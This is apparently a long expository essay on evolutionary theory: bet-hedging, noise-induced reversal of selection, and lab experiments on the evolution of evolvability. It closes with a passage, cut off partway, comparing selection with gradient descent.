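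Wagner (2022) draws a similar distinction between first-order selection, which acts on a mutation's direct effect on fitness, and second-order selection, which acts on its effect on evolvability. Second-order selection is weaker, in that it works only under restrictive conditions. Wagner's example is mutator mutations, which impair DNA repair and so raise the mutation rate. They need not affect fitness directly, and they increase evolvability only if enough of the extra mutations are useful.

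Renshaw-Whitman largely agreed with his critic. In his reply, he confined selection for evolvability at the expense of present fitness to "weird regimes" and compared its standing to that of group selection, which most biologists don't regard as a major force. He also recalled a simulation in which a lineage benefited from making certain mutations catastrophic, but only because the researchers had chosen a suitable mutation rate. He thought this probably never happens in nature. That makes the fragile core a weak example, and his estimate of 30% looks high given these doubts.

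He continued to defend a more modest claim, that a harmful trait can persist if its effect is below the noise floor, and become useful later. His example is again the organism with spare copies of a gene. If a copy lowers fitness by one part in a million, selection can't act on it in a population of 10,000 animals but can in a population of 100 million bacteria. Families of receptors that share a basic structure but respond to different chemicals may have arisen from such copies. He wrote that the copies become useful later "without any need for hyperopia".

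This weaker claim is easier to accept, but under it selection doesn't favour slightly harmful traits that will prove useful over equally harmful ones that won't. Selection can favour the useful ones only if the present population already reflects the future in some way. Draghi and Wagner point out that selection can appear to anticipate the future when it combines information about the past, as it does in a lineage that has lived through many good and bad years. Bet-hedging, Renshaw-Whitman's clearest example of hyperopia, is a case of this kind, because it depends on how fitness varies over the years and doesn't require the harm to be too small for selection to act on.

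## Can noise reverse which strategy selection favours?

In the cases so far, noise weakened selection but never changed which type it favoured. The type with the higher expected number of descendants was still more likely to win. But noise can also push a population in a definite direction. Chance may make some types' numbers vary more than others', and a type with steadier numbers can win despite lower average fitness.

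The size of this effect depends on how many individuals each chance event affects. Demographic noise consists of accidents to individuals, such as a rockfall that kills one animal and misses the next, and it averages out in a large population. Environmental noise doesn't average out, because an event such as a drought affects every plant in a valley at once.

### Good years and bad years

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A risky type doubles its numbers in a good year and shrinks to 40% of them in a bad year, so its average growth factor is 1.2. A safe type grows by a factor of 1.05 every year.

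A population's size after $T$ years is a product of growth factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$N_T = N_0\, w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T, \qquad \ln N_T = \ln N_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln w_t$$

By the law of large numbers, the sum comes close to $T$ times the average of $\ln w$, so the typical growth factor per year is the geometric mean, $e^{\text{average of } \ln w}$. For the risky type this is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.4}$, or 0.894. A lineage of this type therefore typically shrinks by about 11% a year, even though its average growth is 20% a year.

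The table gives sizes as multiples of the starting size.

| Years | Risky type, average | Risky type, typical | Safe type | Chance that the risky type is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 50 | 9,100 | 0.004 | 11 | 10% |
| 100 | 83 million | 0.00001 | 132 | 3% |

The average is so high because of a few extremely lucky histories. Most of the 83 million comes from centuries with around 83 good years, which almost never happen.

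Selection's update rule is still short-sighted, since each year it favours whichever type does better that year. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of risky to safe individuals changes by a factor of 1.90 in a good year and 0.38 in a bad one. These factors multiply, so one year of each kind changes the ratio by a factor of 0.73, and safe individuals win in the long run if good and bad years are equally common.

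If fitness has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across years, and the swings are not too large, then

$$\text{geometric mean} \;\approx\; \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

When $\mu$ is close to 1, this becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/2$, the correction that the population geneticist John Gillespie used in the 1970s for variation between generations. The risky type has a variance of 0.64, and the approximation gives 0.93 instead of 0.894, so it is rough for swings this large. Population size doesn't appear in the formula. A million risky individuals suffer the same bad year as ten do, so the effect works in large populations as well as small ones, unlike the protection that a noise floor gives to a trait that reduces fitness.

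### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a trait bet-hedging if it lowers average fitness but reduces the variance enough to raise the geometric mean. One form is always playing safe. Another is a single genotype producing several kinds of offspring, as when only some of a plant's seeds sprout in the first year.

Suppose a genotype makes a quarter of its offspring risky and the rest safe. Its numbers are multiplied by 1.29 in good years and 0.89 in bad ones. Its geometric mean growth factor is 1.069, compared with 0.894 for the risky type and 1.05 for the safe type, so it outgrows both. Its safe offspring have fewer descendants on average than their risky siblings, but they all carry the same genes, and the genotype does best when it produces both.

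In *Fruit of Preterition*, Renshaw-Whitman describes bet-hedging as taking each action with the probability that it is the best one. He compares it to people who watch a coin land heads 70% of the time and then guess heads on about 70% of later flips. Someone who always guesses heads is right more often, 70% of the time compared with 58%. But if a wrong guess is fatal, a genotype that always guesses heads dies out at the first tail. A genotype that stakes a share $q$ of its offspring on heads has a log growth rate of

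$$0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q) + \text{constant}$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$. Matching the odds is therefore the best strategy when a wrong guess kills. In the example with risky and safe offspring, a bad year is harmful without being fatal, and the best share of risky offspring is about a quarter even though half of all years are good.

### The Gardens and the Heath

In Renshaw-Whitman's own, more extreme model, a tribe chooses between two homes. Each generation in the Gardens, the tribe's numbers multiply by 10 with probability 0.99, and a plague wipes it out with probability 0.01. On the Heath, its numbers always multiply by 1.1. The Gardens have an average growth factor of 9.9, but their geometric mean is zero because a single plague ends the lineage. A tribe in the Gardens has a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

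Renshaw-Whitman concludes that selection favours the Heath only over periods much longer than 100 generations. Over such periods, a mutation that makes a Heath-dweller move to the Gardens is as bad as a fatal one, and he argues that lineages should evolve to prevent it, even if doing so has some disadvantages.

This conclusion holds only if the Heath-dwellers survive until the plague, however, and they may not if both groups compete for the same limited room. In a population of constant size, the ratio of Garden-dwellers to Heath-dwellers rises ninefold each generation. A population of a million, half of each kind, would lose its last Heath-dwellers after about six generations, and the chance of a plague by then is only 6%. The next plague would then kill everyone. A population of a trillion would keep some Heath-dwellers for only about twice as long. A strategy with a better geometric mean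 can win in the long run only if something, such as a separate habitat, keeps it from dying out first.

The choice of the Heath also depends on Renshaw-Whitman's stated simplifying assumption that the tribe chooses as a whole. If members can choose separately, the best strategy is to send 98.9% to the Gardens and keep 1.1% on the Heath. The tribe then typically grows by a factor of 9.3 per generation, compared with 1.1 for a tribe that stays on the Heath. A plague reduces it to about 1% of its size, but two generations later it is larger than before. This is bet-hedging as he defines it, since the Gardens are the better choice 99% of the time, but it gives up very little of the short-run gain.

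### When each individual has its own luck

The risky type does better if its members don't all have bad years together. Suppose it lives in three valleys with independent weather, and its offspring spread evenly among them each year. Its average growth factor is still 1.2, but its geometric mean rises from 0.894 to 1.094, so it beats the safe type. If each individual's luck were independent, the growth factor of 10,000 risky individuals would stay within a percent or two of 1.2 in nearly every year.

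In a small population, some of the variation remains, and Gillespie showed that selection works against it. For example, a population might have 50 individuals of a steady type, which together always leave 50 offspring, and 50 of a variable type, which together leave 60 or 40 with equal chance. The variable type makes up 54.5% of the next generation after good luck and 44.4% after bad luck. The average is 49.5%, just under half, although both types leave 50 offspring on average. Good luck makes the whole generation larger, so ten extra offspring raise the type's share by less than ten missing offspring lower it. This happens only if the total can vary. If it were fixed at 100, ten more of one type would mean ten fewer of the other, and gains and losses would balance.

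For a population of $N$ individuals whose average fitness is close to 1, Gillespie's correction for variation within a generation gives an effective fitness of

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance in the number of offspring per individual. Suppose one type has a mean of 1.01 and a variance of 5, and another has a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 1. The difference in variance outweighs the 1% difference in means if the population is smaller than 400. In species such as oysters, where a few parents may produce most of the surviving young, the variance can be much larger. A difference in variance of 1,000 would outweigh a 1% advantage in populations of up to 100,000.

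High variance also strengthens genetic drift, because the effective population size is roughly $N/\sigma^2$. In both examples, a 1% advantage is close to or below the level of drift at the point where selection reverses, so chance has a large influence on the result. Noise favours the type with lower variance, but only by improving its odds. If two types have the same mean but variances of 1 and 5, and each starts with half the population, the steadier one takes over in five cases out of six.

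Bhat and Guttal (2025), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics for Finite Populations and the Noise-Induced Reversal of Selection*, derived a general form of this effect for populations whose size changes through random births and deaths. They call it the direct mechanism and identify it with bet-hedging. Let $p$ be the share of type 1, $s$ its advantage in growth rate, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ the turnover of the two types, meaning births plus deaths per individual per unit of time. If the types don't mutate into each other, the expected rate of change is

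$$p(1-p)\left[\,s - \frac{\tau_1 - \tau_2}{N}\,\right]$$

Each birth or death is a random event, so the numbers of a type with faster turnover vary more. In a 2024 preprint, Bhat and Guttal consider a type with more births and more deaths than its rival. With one extra birth and 0.99 extra deaths per unit of time, this type grows faster by 0.01, but its expected share falls in any population smaller than 199. The formula also implies that cutting deaths is better than adding the same number of births. Both changes raise the growth rate, but cutting deaths reduces turnover while adding births increases it.

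Bhat and Guttal point out that when growth rates are equal, the balance between this directed force and drift does not depend on population size, because both weaken together as the population grows. A larger population reaches the same odds more slowly.

### Producers and cheats

The direct mechanism depends on a difference in luck between two types in the same population. A type can also change the size of the population, which changes the amount of noise that everyone experiences. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, studied this with producers that make a shared good and cheats that use it without making any.

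Let $x$ and $y$ be the densities of producers and cheats and $q$ the density of the good. Leaving out the noise, the model is

$$\dot x = x\,[\,b(1-\varepsilon) + rq - \kappa(x+y)\,]$$
$$\dot y = y\,[\,b + rq - \kappa(x+y)\,]$$
$$\dot q = g x - \delta q$$

$b$ is the basic birth rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of it that producers give up. The good raises everyone's birth rate by $rq$, and each individual dies from crowding at rate $\kappa(x+y)$. Producers make the good at rate $g$, and it decays at rate $\delta$.

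The two types' growth rates differ only in the term with $\varepsilon$, so cheats always grow faster by $\varepsilon b$ and, without noise, win from any starting mixture. The population is then much smaller than one made up of producers, because nobody makes the good. With one set of values that Constable and colleagues simulated, a patch holds about 28 individuals if all are cheats and about 129 if all are producers.

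To study the effect of noise, they separated fast changes from slow ones. The total population and the amount of the good settle quickly, while the mix of producers and cheats changes slowly because making the good puts producers at only a small disadvantage. On a graph with producers on one axis and cheats on the other, the population soon approaches a line running from all producers to all cheats, then moves slowly along it. Random births and deaths keep pushing the population off the line, but it returns quickly, and the ratio of producers to cheats barely changes as it does.

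These returns are lopsided. With no cost, the line runs from 132 producers to 28 cheats, and its midpoint has 66 producers and 14 cheats. If one cheat dies, the population settles with about 2.4 more producers than before. If one cheat is born, it settles with about 2.3 fewer. Averaged over births and deaths of both types, the number of producers tends to rise. Constable and colleagues expressed this as an extra term in the equation for motion along the line:

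$$\dot x = b x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K_x}\right)\left[\frac{F(x)}{A} - \varepsilon\right] + \text{noise}$$

$K_x$ is the density producers reach on their own, $A$ is the area of the patch, and $F(x)$ is positive whenever producers reach a higher density than cheats. Noise therefore favours producers, opposing the effect of the cost. A larger patch holds more individuals, which weakens the effect of noise but not of the cost.

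Constable and colleagues counted selection as reversed if a single producer is more likely to take over a population of cheats than a single cheat is to take over a population of producers. With no cost, both types are neutral, so a lone producer succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 28 and a lone cheat with a probability of about 1 in 132. With a cost, the condition for a reversal can be written in terms of the population sizes that each type would reach without it:

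$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{cheats}}}\,\ln\frac{N_{\text{producers}}}{N_{\text{cheats}}}$$

For populations of 28 and 132, the limit is 5.6%. Their formula for the probability of a takeover gives the following odds:

| Cost to producers | A producer takes over from cheats | A cheat takes over from producers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
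| 10% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Simulations of individual births and deaths, with 2,000 runs for each setting, agreed well with the theory. If both populations were ten times larger, the limit would fall to 0.56%. Constable and colleagues accept that a single, well-mixed population has to be very small for a reversal at realistic costs, so an ordinary flask would hold too many microbes.

### Many small patches

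Constable and colleagues modelled a large population made up of many small ones by putting the same model on a grid of patches, with a little migration between neighbours. This gives producers a second advantage, because their patches hold more individuals and so send out more migrants. If migration is so rare that each newcomer's descendants take over the patch or die out before the next newcomer arrives, and the good stays within its patch, the largest disadvantage from making the good that producers can overcome doubles, from 5.6% to 11% in the example.

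One simulation had 10,000 patches, each starting with one producer and one cheat, and gave producers a 2% disadvantage. Producers increased and cheats declined in a population that grew to about a million. Noise within patches caused this, although the totals changed as smoothly as if ordinary selection were favouring producers. In the same model without noise, cheats took over. The reversal weakened when individuals or the good moved more freely between patches, and with enough movement it disappeared, because the patches then behaved like one large population.

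Constable and colleagues compare the model with baker's yeast, which releases an enzyme that breaks sucrose down into sugars that nearby cells can use. In an experiment on agar plates by Maclean and Brandon, yeast that did not make the enzyme started at 1% of the population, failed to spread, and was undetectable after about 800 generations. The model predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't show that demographic noise caused it. Producers on a plate also tend to have other producers as neighbours, and yeast cells keep some of the sugar for themselves, which the model leaves out. Constable and colleagues took many of their values from measurements on yeast, including a disadvantage of about 6% for making the enzyme. However, they chose the crowding rate and patch size to illustrate the effect, and the condition is sensitive to both.

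### What counts as winning?

The reversal in a single population also depends on how one defines success. Constable and colleagues note that if producers and cheats start in equal numbers, the cheats are more likely to win because their birth rate is higher. In the example where producers have a 2% lower birth rate, they would take over in 43% of such contests. Producers have the advantage only when newcomers arrive one at a time in a population that has already settled at its normal size.

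McLeod and Day (2019), in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity*, argue that even this comparison leaves out part of the process. A population of 132 producers is harder to invade than one of 28 cheats, but it also produces more mutants. Without a cost, if each individual mutates at rate $\mu$, producers give rise to a successful cheat at a rate of

$$132\,\mu \times \frac{1}{132} = \mu$$

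and cheats give rise to a successful producer at the same rate, since $28\,\mu \times 1/28 = \mu$. The population therefore spends equal time in each state. With a cost of 2%, the rates are about $1.3\,\mu$ and $0.76\,\mu$, and the population consists of producers only about 37% of the time. By this measure, selection has not reversed. Constable and colleagues had mentioned that larger populations are more prone to mutation but left mutation out of their model.

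They also disagree about the extra term in the equation. McLeod and Day point out that it describes the number of producers, whereas evolution is a change in their share. If producing carries no fitness penalty, the expected share does not change. The expected number of producers rises only because the population grows more when producers take over than it shrinks when cheats do.

This criticism is convincing for a single population with recurring mutation, but less so for the grid of patches, which McLeod and Day do not analyse. When invaders come from other patches, producers benefit from having larger populations. At a cost of 2%, a patch of producers converts a patch of cheats about 13 times as often as the reverse happens.

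### Fewer deaths or more births

McLeod and Day measure a type's success by the share of time it spends in the majority. They compare a population's changing composition to a random walk. A walker spends more time where its steps are shorter and rarer, even if every step is equally likely to go either way. Steps are shorter when the population is larger, and rarer when turnover is slower. The time spent at each composition therefore depends on turnover divided by population size. Bhat and Guttal call this the indirect mechanism, because it can affect the long-run outcome without changing the expected direction of the next step.

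In this theory, the effect of helping others depends on whether the help prevents deaths or adds births. Preventing deaths makes the population larger and slows turnover, and both reduce the noise. Adding births also makes the population larger, but it raises turnover, because deaths must match births once the population has settled. The table shows how much the results vary across McLeod and Day's example models, comparing a population in which everyone has the trait with one in which nobody does.

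| Trait | Population size | Turnover per individual | Noise (turnover divided by size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help that prevents 95% of deaths | 1.5 times | 0.05 times | 0.03 times |
| Help that adds births, if crowding causes all deaths | 6 times | 6 times | Unchanged |
| Help that adds births, if some deaths have other causes | 6 times | 2 times | 0.33 times |
| Spite that prevents births | 0.39 times | 0.27 times | 0.68 times |

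The model in the second row is the same kind as Constable and colleagues' single patch. When crowding causes all deaths, a population six times as large has six times the death rate, so the noise stays the same and cannot favour either type. The model in the third row has the same average growth rates but adds deaths that don't depend on crowding. Noise then favours helpers, and in small enough habitats it outweighed a disadvantage of 0.3% of the basic growth rate. Two models can therefore behave identically without noise but differ in whether noise reverses selection.

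In the last row, noise favours the harmful type. As an example of this type, McLeod and Day suggest hermaphrodites that invest too little in the male role, so that some of their partners' attempts to reproduce fail. The population shrinks by 61%, but turnover falls by 73%, so the noise is weaker where spite is common. The spiteful trait in this example does not harm its carrier. Noise can also disfavour help that adds births, and in some models it favours a moderate amount of help over both less and more. It does not generally favour cooperation or traits that benefit the population.

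McLeod and Day found that whether a reversal occurs can also depend on the mutation rate, because frequent mutation keeps the population mixed, while rare mutation lets it spend long periods with only one type.

### Traits that pay through later mutations

Population size can also change the sign of selection on traits that affect which mutations appear. Raynes and Weinreich (2021) call this "sign inversion" in *Sign inversion in selection on ploidy*. In their simulations of asexual populations that were still adapting, selection on ploidy, the number of chromosome sets in a cell, changed sign with population size.

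Earlier theory and experiments with yeast found the same for mutators, which selection favours in large populations and works against in small ones. A mutator produces more harmful mutations, which lower the average fitness of its descendants, and more useful ones, which can carry it to fixation. In a small population, one type usually takes over by chance before a useful mutation arises, so the harmful ones have more influence on the result. In a large population, useful mutations have time to appear and spread, and the mutator is more likely to produce the one that wins.

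## Has selection been seen to favour what pays only later?

A mutator in a large population spreads with the help of useful mutations it has yet to produce. Biologists have looked for other traits that spread because of what they lead to later, mostly in bacteria and in computer programs that copy themselves, since both go through hundreds of generations quickly. When a type starts behind and wins in the end, a convincing experiment has to show whether it was lucky, had an immediate advantage that nobody measured, or had descendants that were better at adapting.

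### Bacteria that won from behind

In a long-running experiment led by Richard Lenski, twelve populations of *E. coli* have evolved under constant conditions for tens of thousands of generations, and the researchers freeze samples along the way. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived a sample from generation 500 of one population. Some of its bacteria carried two mutations that later spread to the whole population, while the others belonged to lineages that died out.

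Woods and colleagues tested two strains of eventual winners and two of eventual losers. All four had become 13–23% fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the eventual winners would have gone extinct after about 350 more generations.

To test whether the eventual winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each strain and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two kinds had coexisted. The first useful mutation to spread raised fitness by 1.8 percentage points more in the eventual winners, but they were still about 4.5% behind. By the end they were 2.1% ahead on average, although not every population descended from a winner beat every population descended from a loser.

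The eventual winners could benefit more from certain mutations than the eventual losers could. Mutations in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others, appeared in 6 of the 20 populations descended from winners and in none of the 20 descended from losers. When Woods and colleagues inserted one such mutation, it greatly improved an eventual winner and had no measurable effect on an eventual loser. An earlier mutation had given the losers a quick gain but made changes to *spoT* nearly useless to them. Other interactions of this kind probably contributed too, since most of the winners' populations had no *spoT* mutation. A higher mutation rate did not explain the winners' success. In eight bacteria sequenced at the end, four from each side, the winners' descendants had gained 16 new mutations and the losers' descendants 15.

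This is much like Jain and colleagues' three-gene trap, except that here the slower lineage survived long enough to overtake the faster one. The environment never changed. Chance mattered mainly in determining which mutations each lineage acquired first, and competition between whole lineages then determined which one won. At generation 500, selection was working against the eventual winners, and it favoured them only after some of their descendants had become fitter than their rivals.

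*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* criticises the measurements. Woods and colleagues measured fitness over a single day, or about seven generations, once at the start and once at the end. Measuring long-term success directly would mean marking the two lineages, letting them compete for hundreds of generations and counting the survivors, many times over. The replays show that the eventual winners were better at adapting. But because the replayed populations evolved separately, the replays don't show how often the winners would have lasted long enough against their rivals to benefit from it.

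### Bacteria that change at random

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, made survival depend on a change in how colonies looked. They grew twelve lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in still and shaken broth for 16 rounds. A round ended when some cells formed colonies that looked different from those of the type that started the round. The researchers then discarded the old type, however well it was growing, and started the next round with cells from a single colony of the new type.

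For eight rounds, every line met this requirement by producing a new mutant each time. In the ninth, two of the twelve lines produced a genotype whose cells switch at random between having a slimy capsule and having none. This genotype forms two kinds of colony, so there could always be one that looked different. Both switchers lasted through the remaining seven rounds. None of the twelve control lines, in which the researchers always kept colonies with the ancestral appearance, produced a switcher.

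Beaumont and colleagues then put one of the switchers through the same regime again but ignored the colony differences that its switching produced, and it went extinct every time. Its survival in the main experiment therefore came from switching, not faster growth.

The mutation that caused switching also made its carriers fitter than their immediate ancestor in still broth. That immediate gain, rather than the ability to switch, explains how this genotype first became common enough to notice. Starting each round from a single colony also helped, because switchers constantly produce some cells that suit the present conditions badly, and faster-growing types would have displaced them in a mixed population.

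The line's history seemed to matter as well. When Beaumont and colleagues repeated one round many times, switchers evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the switcher's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 attempts from the original strain. They concluded that the switching mutation was harmful in the original strain and became useful only after earlier mutations. But Nestmann (2013), in *The role of chance and history*, a doctoral thesis based on the same experiment, found that the mutation raised the original strain's fitness. Switchers also evolved again in three of the four lines that Nestmann revived. The outcome is repeatable, but history's role is less certain than it seemed in 2009.

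In a later review, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (2011), Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues called their own explanation of the result suggestive but "not proven". They mention that another group put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of alternating selection and got no new switchers. Seven rounds may have been too few, since the *Pseudomonas* switchers took nine. They also describe a model by Libby and Rainey in which rare switchers take over a population even if switching slows their growth. Selection in the model can therefore favour a later benefit despite an immediate disadvantage, but the laboratory switcher had no such disadvantage when it arose.

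The result of this experiment came mostly from the changing environment and the rule that eliminated whatever was common. The random switching is a form of noise, but it did not alter selection; selection preserved it, as bet-hedging theory predicts.

### Lineages that died if they could not switch

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, went further and made whole lineages compete. They again used *P. fluorescens*, which can evolve back and forth between two forms. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the broth. The other makes no cellulose and thrives once a mat is there. The researchers started each round from a single colony of one form and gave it six days in one direction, or three in the other, to produce the opposite form by mutation. If it failed, they replaced the lineage with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

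This is lineage selection in a very pure form, since the surviving lineages also multiply by filling the gaps.

Barnett and colleagues ran four sets of eight lineages, with different results:

- In two sets, a lineage that had lost part of its DNA repair took over. Its mutation rate was 300 to 350 times higher across the whole genome.
- One set died out at the 48th change of form.
- In the last set, the general mutation rate stayed normal, but one gene became extremely prone to mutation.

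That gene helps to determine whether a cell makes cellulose. It has a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start that the cell sometimes copies twice by mistake. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them. This disables the gene, and the cell starts making cellulose. Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy, because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair up with the wrong copy. The next mistake often removes the extra sequence, which restores the gene. It can also add more copies, and three extra copies restore the gene too, because they add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

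Each extra copy makes further slips more likely. With one extra copy, the gene mutated this way about 450 times as often as in the starting strain, and with five, more than 10,000 times as often. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died at each change of form fell from 26% to 10%, which raises a lineage's chance of surviving ten changes in a row from 5% to 35%.

The gene became this unstable through a long series of mutations that repeatedly damaged it and then compensated by increasing its transcription, eventually to 30 times the original level. Heavily transcribed DNA mutates more often, so duplications became more likely. Each of these mutations spread because it produced the form that grew best in that round. The usual objection to selection for evolvability assumes that such mutations bring no benefit at first, but Barnett and colleagues point out that these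 did.

A follow-up shows lineage selection more clearly. The researchers started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a change of form every 24 hours. On the first day, most lineages restored the gene by losing the extra copy. All of these failed to change back the next day and died. The few that had instead restored the gene by adding copies became the ancestors of every later lineage. After ten changes, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16. Both routes produced the form required on the first day, so the difference between them affected survival only on the second.

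The unstable gene had another, unplanned benefit. During the six-day rounds, 21% of the new types that arose through the repeated sequence also carried some other mutation, compared with 6% of those that arose in another way. At least some of these extra mutations were useful. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells which switch early in a round have more time left to adapt in other respects.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, somewhat overstates the experiment's novelty by presenting it as the first to show in real time that natural selection can favour features that make a lineage more adaptable. Work on mutators had already shown something similar, as had Woods and colleagues, although as late as 2022 Wagner thought there was little experimental evidence on the subject. The new finding is that the mutation rate rose just where it was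 needed, which happened in one set out of four. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because they strictly enforced selection between lineages, which seldom happens in nature. They expect similar conditions mainly in bacteria that cause disease, which have to evade an immune system repeatedly, often starting from a few cells. Such bacteria do have many genes with unstable repeats, which fits the explanation, although nobody watched those genes evolve.

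### Slow copiers that beat fast ones

In the experiments with bacteria, lineages differed in how well they adapted. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, studied how well lineages withstood damage from mutation. The organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for computing time. From each of 40 ancestors, the researchers evolved two populations, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

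Wilke and colleagues then let the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster program won at low rates and the slower one at high rates. The slower programs were on lower but flatter parts of the fitness landscape, where a mutation does less harm. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

A small calculation shows why it happens. Suppose a program makes $w$ copies per unit of time, each copy has $U$ new mutations on average, and a fraction $h$ of mutations are fatal. The number of working copies is then

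$$w\,e^{-Uh}$$

Let the fast program have $w = 1.5$ and $h = 0.8$, and the slow one $w = 1$ and $h = 0.4$.

| Mutations per copy | Working copies, fast program | Working copies, slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Noise from copying errors produced this result, while the environment stayed constant. But the benefit is hardly delayed. If fatal mutations kill at once, the slow program is already ahead among the surviving offspring. If damaged copies live but can't reproduce, the fast program has more newborn copies at first and, at two mutations per copy, falls behind in the third generation. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* therefore argues that tolerance of mutations is one component of fitness, alongside copying speed. On that view, the flattest type wins at high mutation rates because it is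 the fittest type at those rates.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the effect. When they varied the starting conditions at random, the outcome switched at an average of 2.05 mutations per copy instead of 1.39. Viruses that store their genes as RNA are the obvious natural candidates for the effect, but they usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubted that the result applies to them. Flat populations also lost in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, a simulation of interacting replicators, where steep populations beat them in all but one pairing when both copied at similar rates. But *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* mentions that researchers later extended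 the work to phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

### Is this foresight?

The publicity for the 2025 experiment described it in two ways. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where the work took place, wrote in *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* that the results challenge the view that evolution has no foresight. The Scimex release, *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), called natural selection "fundamentally blind" and said only that some mechanisms "seem to confer" foresight.

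The argument that selection can show foresight depends on conditions repeating. If the same two conditions keep alternating, whatever helped a lineage through earlier changes will probably help it through the next one, so its past can stand in for a forecast. A bacterium with eight extra copies of the sequence is ready for the next change before it comes, because lineages that were not ready have died.

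However, no mutation in the experiment spread because of a benefit that had yet to arrive. Cells multiplied because they grew well in the current round, and lineages because they had already survived a change that others had not. Lineage selection lengthens the objective, since success now covers a whole cycle of change rather than one generation of cells, but the update rule still depends only on past results. The system it produces, a bacterium that prepares for the next change, is far less short-sighted than either the objective or the update rule. Barnett and colleagues similarly write that evolution is blind but that living systems can appear to have foresight, and that a history of repeated encounters explains this.

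The two descriptions therefore fit the same facts when conditions repeat, but lead to different expectations when conditions are new. If past selection works like a forecast, it should also help with a new case that follows an old pattern. In Rago and colleagues' model, for example, plastic organisms could cope with environments they had never met because the cue still meant the same thing. The follow-up with daily changes is a mild example, since the pace was new but the two forms were not. A forecast from the past has no basis for predicting a change that follows no earlier pattern. If selection only rewards benefits already received, any advantage in such a change is a side effect, and a lineage's preparations may be a burden. A bacterium that flips between two forms every day would do badly in an environment that required one stable form.

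In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues tested something close to this with self-copying programs. Two kinds of evolvability emerged together. Some programs evolved so that their mutations tended to produce forms that had been useful before, which sped up adaptation to environments they had already encountered. Higher mutation rates sped up adaptation to new environments. They made it more likely that some variant would happen to fit, but did not direct mutations towards what the new environment required.

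A defender of foresight could reply that even a high mutation rate reflects one regularity, that conditions keep changing. Rainey and colleagues similarly regard their switchers as adapted to "change itself". The rule in that experiment rewarded any new appearance, so being different mattered more than the particular difference. Barnett and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a bacterium with many unstable genes could combine those genes' settings into forms that no ancestor needed.

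Even repeated change does not always make a population more adaptable. *The variability of evolvability*, published in December 2025, simulated populations on different fitness landscapes and found large differences in whether and how evolvability evolved. The pattern of environmental change was not enough to predict the outcome. In some runs, the populations reached a region where adapting to one environment raised their fitness in the other instead of lowering it.

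## Does gradient descent look further than one step ahead?

Selection prepared bacteria for the next change of environment by eliminating the lineages that were not ready for it. Training a neural network doesn't eliminate anything, because an ordinary run has a single set of parameters, which gradient descent adjusts in small steps to reduce the loss. We need to know how much the two processes have in common before applying lessons from evolution to training.

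### Selection as a noisy gradient step

One very simple kind of selection does follow the slope on average. Suppose that a genome is a list of numbers $\theta$ with fitness $f(\theta)$. A parent produces one mutant, $\theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. The mutant replaces its parent with probability $P(d)$, which rises with its fitness advantage $d$ and is one half when $d$ is zero. For a tiny mutation, $d$ is close to $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f$, so the average change in the genome is

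$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\, P(\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f)\right] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon \left(\tfrac12 + P'(0)\,\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f\right)\right] \;=\; P'(0)\, v\, \nabla f$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mutation in each number. The halves cancel because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. What remains is a step up the slope of fitness, which is the same as gradient descent on a loss of $-f$ with a step length of $P'(0)\,v$. Simulated annealing gives a similar result. If a program makes tiny random changes to a network's parameters and accepts them by the annealing rule, the parameters on average follow the slope of the loss. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also argue that evolutionary algorithms and SGD become equivalent in a limit.

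The calculation needs several conditions:

- Fitness depends only on the genome and does not change over time.
- The genome has a fixed length and varies continuously.
- Mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction.
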